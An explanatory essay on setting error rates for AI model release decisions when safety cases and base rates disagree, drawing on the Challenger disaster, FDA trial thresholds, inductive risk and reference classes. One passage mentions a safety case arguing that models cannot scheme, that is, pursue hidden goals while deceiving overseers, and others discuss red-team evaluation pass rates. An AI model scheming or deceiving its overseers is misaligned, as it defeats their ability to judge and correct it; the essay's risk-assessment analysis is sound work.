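# Choosing error rates for AI release decisions when safety evidence and base rates disagree

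## Two estimates of one risk and two ways to be wrong

Before a developer releases an artificial intelligence (AI) model, someone has to judge how likely it is to be unsafe. One usual way is to study the model itself, by testing it, examining its safeguards and arguing from the results. The other is to look at how comparable cases turned out. These methods can produce very different estimates for the same model, and the developer, or a regulator with the power to stop the release, still has to decide. Much of the theory on this problem comes from engineers, physicians and philosophers, who worked on it long before there were AI models to release.

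### What NASA believed about the Space Shuttle

The clearest case of the conflict comes from spaceflight. On 28 January 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke up during launch, killing all seven astronauts. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated. His appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, reported that estimates at NASA of the chance of losing the vehicle and crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The working engineers gave the high figures and management gave the low ones. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

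Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, instead based his estimate on past flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type used for the Shuttle's two boosters. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought this rate was too high for mature rockets, because the count included new designs on their first few flights. He suggested 1 in 50, and perhaps a little under 1 in 100 with special care in selecting parts and in inspection. Each Shuttle carried two boosters, so its risk of a booster failure was about double each of these rates.

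NASA officials replied that the earlier rockets had carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". They had some point, since people do take more care over a crewed rocket and the earlier rockets' record may not apply. But the officials did not show how much the extra care had reduced the risk, and Feynman could not tell whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. His own estimate of the chance of failure was "of the order of a percent".

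NASA's *Space Shuttle Era Facts* lists 135 flights by the end of the programme in 2011 and two losses, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia, or about 1 loss in 68 flights. If the risk on every flight had been 1 in 100,000, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million; at 1 in 100 it would have been about 39%. The engineers' estimate therefore fits the record well. The base rate from older rockets also fits reasonably well at first. At 1 in 25 for each of the two boosters, we would expect two booster disasters in the 25 flights up to and including Challenger's last, and there was one. Over all 135 flights we would expect about eleven, but there was still only one, because Columbia was lost to a piece of insulating foam. The old base rate was therefore far too pessimistic for the later, redesigned Shuttle.

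Later work suggests that wishful thinking by managers does not explain the whole gap, because even a careful, honest analysis of the shuttle would have underestimated the risk. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) compares the risk as NASA later understood it with the risk that a detailed analysis would have found at the time. Just before the Challenger accident, the first figure was about five times the second, because the analysis would have missed or underrated the failures that eventually destroyed Challenger and Columbia.

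*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the Shuttle's risk did not improve appreciably over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. Officials had nonetheless treated the successful flights as evidence of safety. On some of these flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster joints to a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in an experiment, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the seals to erode at all.

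### Names for the estimates and the errors

A safety case is the formal version of the argument that NASA's managers made loosely. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a stated use. It consists of the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the developer persuades her otherwise. British nuclear regulation adopted the method in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) names Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the few AI developers that have begun to use safety cases, and only for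 partial or specific risks.

Ullian's 2,900 rocket flights are a reference class, a set of past cases treated as comparable to the present one. The base rate is the share of that class that turned out badly or, for AI models, unsafe. It depends on which cases are included. Benjamin and colleagues cite a wider class, all launch attempts worldwide from 1957 to 1999, in which 390 of 4,378 failed, or about 1 in 11.

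A release decision can be wrong in two ways. A false release puts out an unsafe model, and a false hold withholds or delays a safe one. Launching Challenger was a false release; grounding a Shuttle that would have returned safely would have been a false hold. The literature has no settled names for these errors. A false release is a "false negative" in a test for danger but a "false positive" in a test for safety, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) uses "false certification" for much the same error.

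False holds also do harm, but they are harder to see because nobody observes what the model would have done if released. One AI developer's risk policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), gives the example of a model that could help people attack computer systems but would help defenders more. Keeping such a model from trusted defenders could leave everyone worse off.

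### Odds and the likelihood ratio

Evidence is easier to handle as odds than as a probability. The odds that a model is unsafe are the probability that it is unsafe divided by the probability that it is safe, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.20/0.80, or 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence bears on the question. It is the probability of seeing that evidence if the model is unsafe, divided by the probability of seeing it if the model is safe. A ratio below 1 favours safety, a ratio above 1 favours danger, and a ratio of exactly 1 means the evidence is worthless for this purpose. To update, one multiplies:

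odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose 20 of 100 models are unsafe, and all of the safe models and half of the unsafe ones pass a test. The likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.5/1, or 0.5. A pass therefore lowers the odds that a model is unsafe from 1:4 to 1:8, which is a probability of 1/9, or about 11%. Counting gives the same answer, because 80 safe models and 10 unsafe ones pass, so 10 of the 90 that pass are unsafe.

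### A running example

Suppose that 20% of comparable past models turned out to be unsafe. The developer's safety team has written a safety case for the new model and estimates a 1% probability that it is unsafe. Of the two people deciding whether to release it, one thinks a false release would be 9 times as bad as a false hold, and the other thinks it would be 50 times as bad. This multiple is the loss ratio, L. These numbers are invented for illustration.

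A loss ratio L implies a release threshold of 1/(1 + L), the highest probability of being unsafe at which release still has the lower expected loss. The threshold is 10% for the first person and about 2% for the second. The base rate of 20% is above both thresholds and the safety team's estimate of 1% is below both, so each person should hold the model if she believes the base rate and release it if she believes the safety case. Knowing her own loss ratio is not enough to settle the decision. If the two had agreed on a probability of, say, 5%, the first would release and the second would hold, and neither would be making a mistake about the evidence.

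### How probable, and how probable is too probable

We estimate the probability that the model is unsafe from evidence, but how high a probability we should accept depends on how serious the errors would be. People often confuse these two questions, and the philosopher Richard Rudner explained why this is tempting. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that how strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, we demand more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He concluded that scientists make value judgements as part of doing science.

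Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, accepted the point about seriousness but drew the opposite conclusion, that the scientist should assign a probability and stop there. If tests on a sample of polio vaccine make it fairly probable that the whole batch is free of live virus, that might be probable enough for inoculating pet monkeys but not children. The hypothesis and the evidence are the same in both cases, so there is no single answer to whether a scientist should "accept" the hypothesis.

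Rudner had already argued in reply that reporting a probability of p means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p. This argument has some force, because an analyst who writes down 1% has chosen which tests to count and when to stop testing, and caution may have shaped those choices. But estimating the risk and deciding whether to release are still separate questions. Another round of tests that confirmed the 5% would not help the decision-makers who agree on that figure and disagree about release.

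For a release decision, Jeffrey's division of labour seems the better working rule. A safety case can blur it, because "safe enough" says both how large the risk is and how much risk is acceptable. Buhl and colleagues avoid this in their own sketch by stating the limit explicitly. They treat the risk as unacceptable if the chance of an event with at least 1,000 deaths is one in ten million per year or more. A reader can dispute that limit without disputing the tests. The NASA officials who said that success was "necessarily" close to certain did not separate the two questions, so Feynman could not tell whether their claim was an estimate or an aspiration.

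A written safety case may have no clear link to the release decision. Google DeepMind produced one arguing that its models were unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals while deceiving their overseers. Outside reviewers, in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), could not tell whether the company had used it in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had meant it as research.

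### Every release rule has two error rates

Any consistent rule for deciding releases from evidence has a false-release rate, the share of unsafe models it releases, and a false-hold rate, the share of safe models it holds back. In the test of 100 models above, releasing every model that passes gives a false-release rate of 50% and a false-hold rate of zero. The 11%, by contrast, is the share of released models that are unsafe, and it would change if the base rate did. Never releasing a model gives a false-release rate of zero and a false-hold rate of 100%. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026), which studies systems that generate answers and check them before returning one, likewise notes that a rule that always abstains controls false releases perfectly but is useless.

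A developer who chooses a test because it is standard also sets both of these error rates, even without calculating them. Suppose the developer releases any model with a clean result, meaning that testers observed no harmful behaviour. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates how often a model that responds harmfully to 1 prompt in 1,000 would pass. With the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT, a public test set, such a model would pass 73% of the time. Getting that below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, but the longer test also holds back more safe models. If we count a model as safe when it responds harmfully to only 1 prompt in 10,000, the same arithmetic, which treats the prompts as independent, gives a false-hold rate of 3% with 313 prompts and 26% with 3,000.

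For decades, older fields have used cutoffs without justifying them. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) found no published reason for the cutoffs that manufacturers had set for HIV blood tests. One test flagged 17 of every 100 uninfected samples and caught 95% of infections, while another flagged 5 and caught 92%. The manufacturers had chosen the cutoffs for screening donated blood, where a false alarm wastes a pint of blood, and did not change them when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people. Aircraft inspection was worse. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens around 17 bases and asked technicians to find the cracks. Some technicians raised almost no false alarms and others flagged nearly every sound specimen, so whether a sound part passed depended heavily on who inspected it.

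A numerical limit does not by itself establish a rule's false-release rate. The developer whose policy mentions cyber defenders will deploy a system only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions on an internal benchmark. This rule is clear and checkable, but its false-release rate is the share of dangerous systems that would score below the limit, which no one can work out from the limit alone.

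A decision-maker with estimates of 20% and 1% has three broad options. She can judge how bad each kind of error would be and derive a threshold for acceptable risk, but she will still need a probability to compare with it. She can use a rule from statistical decision theory that needs no agreed probability, such as minimax, which picks the option with the least bad worst case and which Jeffrey called a counsel of extreme pessimism. Or she can compromise on a value or an action somewhere between those the two estimates support, without deriving it from the evidence or from how bad each error would be.

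## Setting the release threshold from the costs of error

Before seeing any evidence about the model, a decision-maker can work out how much risk to accept if she can say how much worse one kind of error would be than the other. She starts with the four possible outcomes of a release decision.

### The loss table and the threshold

| | The model is unsafe | The model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Release** | Cost of a false release | 0 |
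| **Hold** | 0 | Cost of a false hold |

Each cost in the table is the extra loss compared with making the right decision about the same model, so right decisions have a cost of zero. The table leaves out money already spent on training because the release decision can't change it. Jeffrey pointed out that choosing between two actions requires only the ratios of such differences, so nobody has to put an absolute value on any outcome.

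Let p be the probability that the model is unsafe. The expected loss of each action is the loss it risks, multiplied by the probability of suffering that loss:

- release: p × cost of a false release
- hold: (1 − p) × cost of a false hold

Releasing is at least as good as holding when its expected loss is no larger:

p × cost of a false release ≤ (1 − p) × cost of a false hold

Dividing both sides by the cost of a false hold leaves only the loss ratio, L:

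p × L ≤ 1 − p

Adding p × 1 to both sides gives p × (1 + L) ≤ 1, and therefore

p ≤ 1/(1 + L)

The right-hand side is the release threshold, p*. A simpler way to state the rule is to release the model if the odds that it is unsafe are no higher than 1/L.

With L = 9 the threshold is 1/10, or 10%. With L = 50 it is 1/51, or about 2%. If we count a false hold as one unit of loss, the running example gives these expected losses:

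| Loss ratio | Probability unsafe | Expected loss if released | Expected loss if held | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 20% (base rate) | 1.80 | 0.80 | Hold |
| 9 | 1% (safety case) | 0.09 | 0.99 | Release |
| 50 | 20% (base rate) | 10.00 | 0.80 | Hold |
| 50 | 1% (safety case) | 0.50 | 0.99 | Release |

The two estimates fall on opposite sides of both thresholds, but the decision-maker with L = 9 has more room for error. The safety case's 1% could be too low by a factor of ten before release became the wrong choice at L = 9, but by a factor of only about two at L = 50.

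The rule entered medicine in the 1970s, when the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how probable a disease must be before treatment is worthwhile. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) gives this threshold as 1/(1 + r), where r is the cost of failing to treat a sick patient divided by the cost of treating a healthy one. Withholding a model from release corresponds to treating the patient. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added the option of ordering a test first, which produces two thresholds, and testing is worthwhile only when the probability of disease lies between them.

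It is easy to put incompatible numbers into the formula. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) describe a patient who has had a blood clot and may have another. Doctors diagnose a recurrence by finding a new clot, so the clot is both the disease whose probability enters the formula and the harm that enters the costs. They warn that this counts the clot twice.

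An estimate of the expected loss from releasing an AI model can mistakenly discount for the chance of an accident twice. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of containing an exploitable flaw, and such a flaw has a 10% chance of leading to an accident with a loss of 900 units. If "unsafe" means having the flaw, the probability is 10% and the average loss is 90. If "unsafe" means leading to an accident, the probability is 1% and the loss is 900. The expected loss is 9 under both definitions. But multiplying 1% by 90 discounts twice and gives 0.9. This matters when a base rate comes from past accidents and a safety case comes from tests for flaws, since the two figures may differ simply because they measure different things.

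### A different error rate for each disease

Drug regulators can also make two errors, approving a useless drug or rejecting a useful one. Clinical trials usually limit the chance of approving a useless drug to 2.5%, whatever the disease. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) calculated what this limit would be if the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set it by weighing the costs of the two errors.

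They modelled a trial that gives a new drug to one group of patients, and a placebo or the existing treatment to another group of the same size. The drug either does nothing except cause side effects, or improves the average result by one-eighth of a standard deviation, which is small compared with the variation between patients. Each possibility starts with a probability of 50%. The regulator approves the drug if the difference between the groups exceeds a cutoff.

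Approving a useless drug exposes all future patients to its side effects, and rejecting a useful one leaves them all with the disease. The trial also does harm, because patients who take a useless drug suffer its side effects and each extra patient in the trial delays a useful drug for everyone else. Montazerhodjat and Lo set the harm from this delay, for each extra patient per group, at 0.004% of the harm from rejecting the drug, so the delay from a trial with 1,000 patients per group does 4% as much harm as rejection.

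The cost of each error came from the US Burden of Disease Study 2010. For each disease, they added the number of deaths to the number of years lived with disability, which weights illness by its severity on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). They then divided by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. The result is an average loss per patient, which was 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. The same formula, applied to the adverse effects of medical treatment, gave 0.07, which they used as the cost of side effects for every drug. Finally, they found the trial size and the cutoff that together had the lowest expected cost. The results for seven of their 25 diseases were:

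| Disease | Loss per patient | Patients per group | Optimal false-approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 1,373 | 14.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 1,633 | 8.1% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2,087 | 2.8% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |
| Chronic kidney disease | 0.04 | 2,447 | 1.1% |

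The optimal rate was above the conventional 2.5% for 20 of the 25 diseases. In the version published under the same title, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) put the optimal rate at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

These rates differ from thresholds, though the two are easy to confuse. For pancreatic cancer, approving a useless drug does about a tenth as much harm as rejecting a useful one (0.07 against 0.71). Putting 0.1 into the formula in place of L gives a threshold of 91%, so the regulator should approve a drug unless she is more than 91% sure that it is useless. She is exactly 91% sure about a drug that only just reaches the cutoff. The cutoff would let through 27.9% of all the useless drugs that companies might test and nearly 99% of the useful ones. Since the model assumes that a drug is equally likely to be useful or useless before testing,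 about 22% of approved drugs would be useless. The 91%, 27.9% and 22% figures all describe the same rule, and a developer who says that she accepts "a 10% risk of error" could mean any of these three measures.

The finding for pancreatic cancer depends less on trial size than the one for prostate cancer. Prostate cancer affects 3.7 million Americans, so the optimal trial under the model is very large, and a large trial can have a strict cutoff without missing many useful drugs. A conventional trial might have 1,150 patients per group. At that size, Montazerhodjat and Lo's formula gives an optimal false-positive rate of about 5% for prostate cancer and about 24% for pancreatic cancer, both above the FDA's 2.5%. So the FDA's standard is too lax for prostate drugs only if the FDA also requires larger trials.

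A regulator who knows her loss ratio exactly still needs some estimate of how often the things she tests turn out to be bad before she can choose an error rate. If a pancreatic cancer drug has a 60% chance of working instead of 50%, the optimal error rate rises from 27.9% to 51.2%. Montazerhodjat and Lo assumed even chances because researchers are supposed to begin a trial uncertain which treatment is better, but they acknowledged that the FDA often knows more than that. *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials* (2026) comments on the FDA's later draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine trial results with earlier information.

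### What to count for an AI model

There is no burden-of-disease table for AI models, so a decision-maker has to estimate the two costs herself. In the drug study, the number of patients multiplies both costs, so it does not affect their ratio. The number of users also has little effect on the ratio for a model that sometimes gives bad medical advice, because more users means more harm if the model is unsafe and more benefit if it is safe. But if the danger is that one user will make a biological weapon, the victims need not be users. Halving the number of users would then halve the benefit of a safe model but might reduce the harm from an unsafe one by much less, in which case L would rise.

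How easily the developer can correct each error also matters. She can end a false hold by releasing the model later, so *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* treats the cost of a false hold as the cost of an unnecessary delay. If a model would be useful for a year before something better replaced it, a three-month hold loses about a quarter of the model's benefit. Counting the whole benefit as lost would make L four times too small.

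Whether developers can undo the release of an unsafe model depends on how they released it. They can withdraw a model that runs on their own servers, although perhaps not before someone has done serious harm with it. If they have published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, they cannot get them back. The same model may therefore need a much lower risk threshold for publishing its weights than for offering it as an online service.

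Developers can easily leave out forgone benefits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* contrasts ISO 31000, which treats opportunities as well as dangers as part of risk, with ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. A developer who filled in the loss table using only harms from the model would enter zero for a false hold. L would then be infinite, and she could never release a model with any chance of being unsafe. The table would show no loss even from holding back a model that helps cyber defenders more than attackers.

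Harm that would happen anyway should not count either. Suppose a false release would cause 50 units of harm and a false hold would cause 1, but rival models would cause 41 of the 50 even if the developer held hers back. Her release adds only 9 units, so L is 9 rather than 50. The two people in the running example could agree on every fact about the model and disagree only about whether to make this deduction.

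Developers have an obvious reason to like this argument, and it is easy to apply it only to the harm and not to the benefit. If rivals would supply 82% of the harm, they may also supply 82% of the benefit. The loss from a false hold would then be only 0.18 units, and L would be 9/0.18, or 50 again. Rivals' decisions may also depend on the developer's own. If each of several developers assumes that the others will release, all of them may release, including those who would have held if the others had. A regulator who can hold back all the models at once does not need to discount for what rivals would release. The regulator's ratio may also differ from a developer's because they may count different people's losses.

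### When nobody can measure the costs

Even a careful decision-maker may be unable to turn all of this into one number. Nixon and colleagues think this is the main reason that Pauker and Kassirer's rule never spread far beyond teaching. Their remedy is to start with the probability and find the loss ratio at which the decision flips. Setting p equal to 1/(1 + L) and solving for L gives

L at which the decision flips = (1 − p)/p

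If a system has a 20% probability of being unsafe, the decision changes from release to hold when a false release would be more than 0.80/0.20, or 4, times as bad as a false hold. The decision-maker then only has to judge whether the ratio is above 4.

Nixon and colleagues apply this to a healthy 40-year-old woman who has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms of infection. She has about a 6% chance of developing symptoms, so antibiotics are worthwhile only if failing to treat her would be at least about 16 times as bad as treating her unnecessarily. They consider her health first, then public health effects such as antibiotic resistance, and then financial costs. They doubt that her health alone justifies a ratio of 16, and think the other two considerations favour leaving her untreated. So they recommend waiting, as current guidelines do, without having to add the three considerations together.

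In the running example, the decision changes at L = 4 if we believe the base rate and at L = 99 if we believe the safety case. Someone whose loss ratio is below 4 should release the model on either estimate, and someone whose ratio is above 99 should hold it on either. The choice of estimate matters only for ratios between 4 and 99. Ratios of 9 and 50 are well inside this range. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives the example of a regulator whose ratio of 100 is just outside it, so she would hold the model even if she fully accepted the safety case.

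This method requires less of the decision-maker, but it still relies on the probability. Nixon and colleagues discuss a survey in which 553 medical practitioners generally overestimated the chance of disease. A doctor who thinks the chance is 20% when it is really 5% will look for a ratio of 4 instead of 19. Someone who already wants to release a model may also decide that a false release is a little less bad than the flip point requires. They can guard against this by writing down a range for L before they see the estimates.

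One can also work backwards from an existing rule to the conditions under which it would be best, as Montazerhodjat and Lo did for the conventional 2.5% trial. With a 90% chance of detecting a useful drug, that trial would be the best design for a disease that affected about 17,500 Americans with a severity of 0.02, which is milder than any of the 25 diseases they studied. A developer could check her own release rule by asking what loss ratio would make it sensible and whether she would defend that ratio in public.

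### When one possible loss outweighs everything else

A bad enough outcome seems to make the rest of the calculation pointless. If L is a million, the threshold is about one in a million, and a base rate or a safety case probably could not show that a new model's risk is that low. If the loss is infinite, the threshold is zero.

Large benefits cause the same problem in the other direction. Jeffrey imagined that knowledge is worth 1,000 times the effort of seeking it, which would make inquiry rational even with a 0.001 chance of success. He noted that Pascal's wager, which defends religious faith by the size of the possible reward, has the same form. A supporter of release could likewise suppose that a model has a tiny chance of preventing a pandemic. Once both costs include enormous, speculative amounts, L could be almost anything.

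The cost of a false release is an average over all the ways a model could be unsafe, which removes part of the problem. If the worst case is a million deaths and a false hold costs the equivalent of 100 lives, comparing these directly gives L = 10,000 and a threshold of 0.01%. But if only 1 in 1,000 unsafe models would cause the worst case, and the others would do little harm, the average is 1,000 deaths, so L is 10 and the threshold is about 9%. The threshold now depends on the 1 in 1,000 figure, however, which may be no easier to estimate than the probability we started with.

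Another reply is to put an upper limit on losses. The drug study has one built in, because no patient can lose more than 1, the value for death. This kind of limit rules out infinite losses, but it can still leave L in the millions if the harm could reach most of the world's population. A much lower limit would help more, but it is hard to defend, because capping the loss at 1,000 deaths, for example, means treating a million deaths as no worse than 1,000.

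A third approach is to take catastrophes out of the loss table and set a separate ceiling on their probability. Buhl and colleagues' limit on the yearly chance of a mass-casualty event is one example. Douglas (2000) reports another in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*: for chemicals that cause cancer by damaging DNA, US regulators have long accepted a lifetime risk of up to one in a million. Choosing a ceiling still requires weighing costs. If we treat the cancer limit as a threshold, it implies that a case of cancer is about a million times as bad as the cost of sparing one person the exposure. A ceiling can also raise the risk of catastrophe by blocking a model that carries a small risk but would prevent a larger one.

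For losses of this size, a ceiling still seems more workable than a threshold derived from L, because people can argue more usefully about a stated probability than about exactly how bad a million deaths would be. The ordinary loss table can then cover the remaining harms. *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* cites the Manhattan Project, whose scientists had to be confident that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. Rudner asked what probability they had required, why they had thought it high enough, and whether they had consciously considered the question.

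### Value judgements inside the estimate

Under the threshold rule, the safety team determines p and whoever makes the decision determines L. This division of labour is Jeffrey's, and he added that scientists cannot avoid it by adopting the strictest user's standard, because that would be too strict for everyone else. If one customer wants a model for advising surgeons and another wants one for writing advertisements, a standard of "safe" that suits the first will be too strict for the second.

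Rudner objected that reporting a probability is itself an act of acceptance. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not "accept" hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses, but he listed the objection among the weightiest difficulties for his view. Douglas developed it with a real case. She wrote about inductive risk, the philosopher Carl Hempel's term for the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. She argued that scientists run this risk at every stage of their work, including stages that decision-makers never hear about.

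In 1978, Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats that had received dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years. US regulators relied heavily on it to set dioxin limits. Pathologists examined slides of the female rats' livers for the original study, examined the same slides again in 1980 for the Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 for the paper industry, and counted a different number of tumours each time. In 1990 the seven pathologists disagreed about some of the slides and settled those by majority vote. Maine then relaxed its dioxin rules.

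If pathologists examining rats given dioxin call every doubtful growth harmless, they will miss some cancers, but calling them all malignant will make dioxin look more dangerous than it is. Hiding each rat's dose would normally keep this from distorting the comparison between rats, but it could not here because the higher doses had also caused liver damage that the pathologists could see. Most of the doubtful growths were on the slides showing that damage. Douglas concluded that the pathologists had to consider which mistake would be worse, because people who read only the final counts could not make that judgment for them.

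Testers of AI models make similar judgements when they decide whether an answer is harmful. Suppose that 2 answers in 1,000 are clearly harmful and another 8 are doubtful. The rate of harmful answers is 0.2% if the testers exclude the doubtful ones and 1% if they include them. If they report the higher figure to be safe, and the decision-maker's L already reflects her own caution, then caution is counted twice. If they report the lower figure to avoid a fuss, they in effect reduce her L without telling her.

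Philosophers still disagree about how far this argument applies. Brian MacGillivray has defended the ideal of value-free risk assessment against it. Replying in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) accept that his criticisms work against some versions of the argument, but maintain that scientific enquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

Jeffrey's division of labour applies to release decisions only in a weaker form. The safety team should still report a probability and leave L to someone else, but it should also report how the probability would change if it had settled the doubtful cases the other way. If the safety case's 1% would have become 3%, a decision-maker with L = 9 can release the model at either figure, but one with L = 50 can release it only at 1%, so her decision depends on how the team classified those cases.

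## What a base rate says and which comparison class to use

A release threshold is useful only with a probability to compare with it. That probability can be estimated from the details of the case or by counting past cases, but both methods have weaknesses. Psychologists have found that forecasts based on the details of a case tend to be optimistic, and the result of counting depends on which past cases someone chooses to include.

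### Inside and outside views

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called these two methods the inside view and the outside view. A forecaster taking the inside view predicts from the details of the case, such as the plan and foreseeable obstacles. One taking the outside view sets most of those details aside and looks at how similar cases ended. A safety case is mostly an inside view, and a base rate is an outside view. EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* notes that people also use "outside view" to mean taking other people's opinions into account.

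*Timid choices and bold forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) gives an example from Kahneman's own work, reprinted in *Kahneman's planning anecdote*. In 1976 he was on a team writing a course on judgement and decision-making for Israeli high schools. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman recalled that after a year the team had drafted a couple of chapters and tried out a few lessons, and everyone felt they had made good progress. When he asked each member to write down how long a complete draft would take, the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months.

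Kahneman then asked one member, an expert in curriculum development, how long similar teams had taken from the same stage. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He thought this team was slightly below average. He had known about the other teams all along, but nobody had thought to use that information to estimate how long this team would take. The team dropped the subject and finished about eight years later.

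Kahneman and Lovallo argue that people treat their own problem as unique and base their predictions on a plan, neglecting the statistics of the past. They also describe an opposite bias in choices, where people are too cautious about a single gamble when they ignore how its risk would average out over the many they will take. A developer who thinks of each release as unique could therefore underestimate its risk and be too reluctant to accept the risk she does see.

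One school project is weak evidence, but experiments support the same conclusion. *Inside the planning fallacy* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 2002) describes research in which Japanese students expected to finish their essays an average of 10 days before the deadline. They finished 1 day before it. When asked about similar work in the past, they said they had finished it an average of 1 day before the deadline too.

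These results are a reason to suspect that a safety team's 1% is too low, but they don't show by how much. The students were forecasting how long a task would take, and nobody had checked their forecasts for flaws as a reviewer checks a safety case. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has also objected that the outside view did well in such experiments because the new case closely resembled the old ones. A new AI model may resemble earlier models less than one essay resembles another, and the differences may be exactly what makes it dangerous.

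### One model, many classes

A new model can be grouped with its developer's other models, with all the frontier models that any developer has released, or with the few models that can work unsupervised for days. The share of unsafe models may differ between these groups, which philosophers call the reference class problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the problem affects every account of probability informative enough to guide action, not only those that define probability as a frequency. He answered that probabilities are always conditional on something. The model has one probability of being unsafe given that it is a frontier release, and another given that this developer made it, but no single probability of being unsafe. He accepted that we must still decide which of these probabilities to act on.

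The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. A narrower class has more in common with the new case but contains fewer cases, and the narrowest possible class contains only the new model, whose outcome nobody knows. In *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem*, the legal scholar Edward Cheng (2009) proposed choosing between classes with statistical methods that reward accurate predictions and penalise complexity, but these methods need a lot of data. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that they can reduce the problem for someone making many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. An insurer with a million drivers can check which groupings predict accidents, but a regulator with a few dozen AI releases can't do much of this.

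She can still ask whether cases in the class fail for the same reasons as the new model might, whether anyone would have noticed if they had failed, and whether the failure rate has been stable. Four candidate classes compare as follows:

| Class | Shared causes | Detection of failures | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's earlier models | Strong: similar training, staff and safeguards | Depends on how hard the developer looks | Poor: newer models can do more |
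| All frontier releases | Mixed: developers work differently | Uneven: some failures never become public | Poor, for the same reason |
| Incidents in testing | Strong for the model's behaviour, weaker for its use | Good for whatever the testers look for | Poor: the tests change too |
| Other hazardous technologies | Weak for mechanisms, better for organisations | Good when failures are explosions or crashes | Varies: mature designs fail less often |

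Incidents in testing are useful for finding causes of failure, but they give a rate per test run, and a release decision needs the probability that the model is unsafe. A model that misbehaves in 1 test run in 1,000 may be almost certain to misbehave for someone once it has millions of users, so the probability that it is unsafe is not 0.1%. Rockets and reactors have long records, but they fail for different reasons than language models do. Their records are better evidence about how often organisations misjudge their own safety, as NASA did before Challenger.

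The two remaining classes include only released models, so they omit the ones that developers held back. If those were the most worrying ones, the rate among released models will be too low for a new model that has not yet passed the same checks. Kahneman's expert would have made a similar mistake if he had counted only the teams that finished.

It seems best to start from the base rate for all frontier releases, because this class is large enough to contain some failures, and then adjust for the developer's own record. The size of the adjustment should depend on how much evidence that record provides.

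### What 12 safe models prove

Suppose that the 20% in the running example is the rate among all frontier releases, and that the developer objects that none of her own 12 earlier models turned out to be unsafe. If each model independently had a probability r of being unsafe, the chance of 12 safe ones in a row would be (1 − r)¹². The 95% upper bound is the value of r at which this chance falls to 5%:

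(1 − r)¹² = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 22%

The developer's record is therefore evidence against a rate much above 22%, but it does not rule out 20%. At that rate, about 7% of developers with 12 models would have a clean record by luck. The developer would need 29 safe models to bring the upper bound below 10%, the threshold for L = 9, and about 150 to bring it below 2%, the threshold for L = 50. By the same calculation, the Shuttle's 24 successful flights before Challenger gave an upper bound of about 12%.

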